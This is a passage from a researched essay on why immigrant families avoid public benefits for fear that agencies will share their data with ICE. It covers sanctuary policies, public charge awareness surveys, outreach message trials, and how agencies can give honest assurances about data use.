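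State and city laws can stop officials from volunteering information, but they offer much less protection against a valid federal demand. Law360's *NYC Sanctuary Policies Survive Trump Admin. Lawsuit* reports that New York City's sanctuary policies survived a federal lawsuit. Yet in November 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the city to give ICE the names and birthdays of certain men living in a Bronx shelter.

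ICE had asked for the names of everyone in the shelter, which sleeps more than 2,000 people. *Federal judge rules Mamdani administration must give ICE names of Bronx shelter* (Higgins, 2026) reports that, under the order, a court-appointed official will limit the list to residents with "serious criminal histories." The city had fought four such subpoenas since August 2025, and its resistance gained time and a shorter list. The city could hardly have avoided the problem by not collecting names, because a shelter has to know who is sleeping there.

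Some evidence suggests that immigrants care about these limits. Alsan and Yang found a smaller response to Secure Communities in sanctuary cities. In a 2017 telephone survey in San Diego, researchers randomly assigned 594 undocumented Mexicans to imagine either that local police were working with ICE on deportation raids or that police had refused to. Of those who imagined cooperation, 69.6 percent said they would be less likely to use public services that required their contact information, a significantly higher share than among those who imagined a refusal. The survey measured intentions and compared two extremes, so an actual sanctuary law would probably change behavior less.

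Even a strong statute doesn't remove worry by itself. Before the 2020 census, many foreign-born people worried that the Census Bureau would share their answers despite Title 13, the law that keeps them confidential. Their worry had some historical basis. In 1942, Congress suspended an earlier version of this protection during World War II. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the bureau had given the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

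### Explaining the rules

After the Biden administration dropped the 2019 public charge rule in March 2021, many immigrant families heard little about it. In a poll of 1,000 people in immigrant families that September, 22 percent had heard "a lot" about the reversal, according to *Most immigrant families unaware Biden has reversed Trump's hardline 'public charge' rule*. No Kid Hungry (2021), the anti-hunger campaign that paid for the poll, described more than three in four families as unaware. That figure seems to include everyone who had heard less than "a lot," so some of those families probably knew a little. Brookings, a research organization, urged the administration to publicize the change.

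Knowledge was still poor two years later. In a 2023 survey of 3,358 immigrants, only one in four knew that using health, housing or food programs would not hurt a person's chances of getting a green card, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. One in six believed that it would. Nearly six in ten were unsure, and a clear notice ought to help them more easily than people who are convinced of the opposite.

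Participants in the Los Angeles focus groups wanted such a notice to list both who was exempt from the test and who wasn't, because it reassured them to find themselves on one list and not on the other. They also wanted a date, a phone number and a website where they could check the information. Most didn't know that a child's benefits would not count against a parent. Some Chinese and Vietnamese translations had added to the confusion.

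The same lists could frighten people now. In December 2019, when the list of benefits that counted was short, the California Health Care Foundation warned that seeing Medi-Cal and food stamps on it might scare even exempt families. An accurate list under the 2026 rule includes both programs.

Participants in these groups considered government agencies the most credible source on public charge, ahead of immigrant advocacy organizations, although advocates often recommend community messengers because immigrants trust them. Some lawyers and social workers had added to the confusion by advising people to be cautious. All the participants lived in Los Angeles. The groups met more than five years before CMS shared Medicaid records with ICE, so participants might answer differently today.

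An assurance about data may be most convincing when the person giving it has something to lose. One of the navigators interviewed for *Designing Beyond Language* told clients that they could take legal action against her if she shared their information. Unlike a promise that data is secure, this tells clients who is responsible and what they can do about a breach. But the navigator can vouch only for herself, because she has no control over the agency's copy of a form once she helps someone submit it.

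### Trials of outreach messages

No published randomized trial seems to have tested whether explaining the public charge test brings exempt families back to benefits. In the September 2021 poll, 50 percent said that knowing about the reversal made them more likely to use programs. But people often don't act on the intentions they report in polls, and nobody tracked whether these families enrolled.

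Trials of other messages show that information can make a large difference when people lack it. In one, telling randomly chosen low-income immigrants that they qualified for a waiver of the citizenship application fee raised the share who applied from 24.5 to 33.1 percent. But these people were already interested in becoming citizens, which requires sending DHS a lot of personal information, so fear of the government was probably not what had held most of them back.

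Effects are usually smaller. Four experiments in California, with 542,804 people in total, tested messages about tax credits and stimulus payments. The messages raised take-up by 0.14 to 2 percentage points, and changing the wording made little difference. In Denver, renters who received a mailer that tried to reduce shame were 11 percent more likely to apply for rental assistance than those who received a plain one.

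*Retargeting Social Media Outreach for SNAP Take-up* (Rogers, 2024) found no significant effect from Facebook ads aimed at more than 16,000 eligible Californians who had nearly finished a SNAP application. People who stop that late already know the program exists. Some may have stopped because a question on the form worried them, and an ad that repeats the invitation to apply doesn't address that worry.

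One field experiment tested privacy messages, though for a health app. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) describes how researchers ran 14 versions of an online ad for Louisiana's COVID-19 exposure app in February 2021. Some told people that the data stayed on their device, some that they controlled what they shared, and some only that the app would not harm their privacy. Other versions added that the app used information about who had been near them. The effects of the privacy messages varied with the rest of the ad and with who saw it, so no single message worked best for everyone. Clicking on an ad is also a much smaller step than giving a government agency an address.

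A benefit agency could test its own messages cheaply. Researchers in Connecticut have planned a pilot with 250,000 households on Medicaid, some of which will get a text message about SNAP or an offer of help with applying. A similar trial could add a sentence about who can see the application to randomly chosen messages, then compare its effect on enrollment in neighborhoods with many and few noncitizens. An increase only in neighborhoods with few noncitizens would suggest that the sentence reassured the people with the least to fear.

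### Promises that a later government can cancel

Poor publicity can't explain all of the avoidance that Gonzalez and colleagues still found in 2023. Some people in the Los Angeles focus groups hesitated even after the moderators had answered their questions, because they thought, correctly, that the rules could change at any time.

The Medicaid promise failed in a more damaging way, because people who had relied on it couldn't take their addresses back.

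| Protection | Example | What a later government had to do, or would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | ICE's promise about health coverage applications | Withdraw it and explain why |
| Regulation | The 2022 public charge rule | Propose and publish a new rule, which took ten months from proposal to start date |
| Statute | Confidentiality of tax returns | Persuade Congress to change it, or break it and risk losing in court |
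| No record | Identity documents that New York City stopped keeping in 2017 | Collect the information again |

A promise can therefore restore confidence if a later government would find it hard to cancel. In an earlier example, a 20 percent chance that a new government would reverse the rule put the mother's risk at 5 percent. If a statute halved the chance of reversal, her risk would fall to 2.5 percent, just below her threshold. A press release from a friendlier administration might not change her estimate.

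Congress or a state could also require by law that the terms in force when someone applies continue to govern that application. A later legislature could repeal the law, but an agency could not change the terms on its own. Before changing the promise in the Medicaid case, the agencies only had to consider the people who had relied on it.

Deletion rules and legal protections may take years to restore confidence. Families can see a new notice immediately, but they can't watch an agency delete a file or know how a court will rule. Outside audits could help by checking that agencies delete the data. The best evidence might be a case in which a government demands records and gets nothing because the agency no longer has them.

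### When reassurance is honest

In 2020, the California Health Care Foundation recommended telling undocumented young adults newly eligible for Medi-Cal that information from their applications "won't be shared with immigration." This matched ICE's policy at the time. Five years later, CMS had to send DHS data that included noncitizens in California's state-funded coverage. Young adults who enrolled in 2020 because of that assurance could have been among them.

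There is a serious case for reassuring people anyway. No Kid Hungry (2024) notes that 87 percent of immigrants' children are US citizens, and many qualify for school meals, SNAP or WIC. If a warning keeps 1,000 of these children off food aid and protects one relative from deportation, it may do more harm than good. Some parents would also never have thought about ICE without the warning. Experiments on confidentiality promises show that a long assurance can make people suspicious too.

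If the reassurance turns out to be wrong, the mother's brother bears the loss, not the agency, and nobody has asked him. An agency that wants higher take-up, or a company that wants more people to use its assistant, also has a reason to understate the risk. A parent can act on an honest warning by applying only for her son, leaving her own status blank, or calling instead of typing.

Agencies can be honest without listing every possible danger. No caseworker can guarantee "We will never share your information," because that depends on future governments. But an agency controls what it asks for, so it can say, "We do not ask for your brother's immigration status, so please do not tell us." For an address, it could state who can obtain it under current law, whether that law could change and when the notice was last updated. Some families will decide not to apply after reading this. If their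 fear is well founded, the agency should try to reduce the risk, because a more comforting notice would only persuade them to accept the risk.

Honesty also means telling people when the facts change. In Orange County, California, the Office of Immigrant and Refugee Affairs posted a message saying that the federal government had ordered the transfer of Medicaid data and explaining which details it covered. The message may have frightened some people away from Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, and it came too late for anyone whose address the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had already sent. But it let families who were about to apply or renew decide with roughly the same information the county had.
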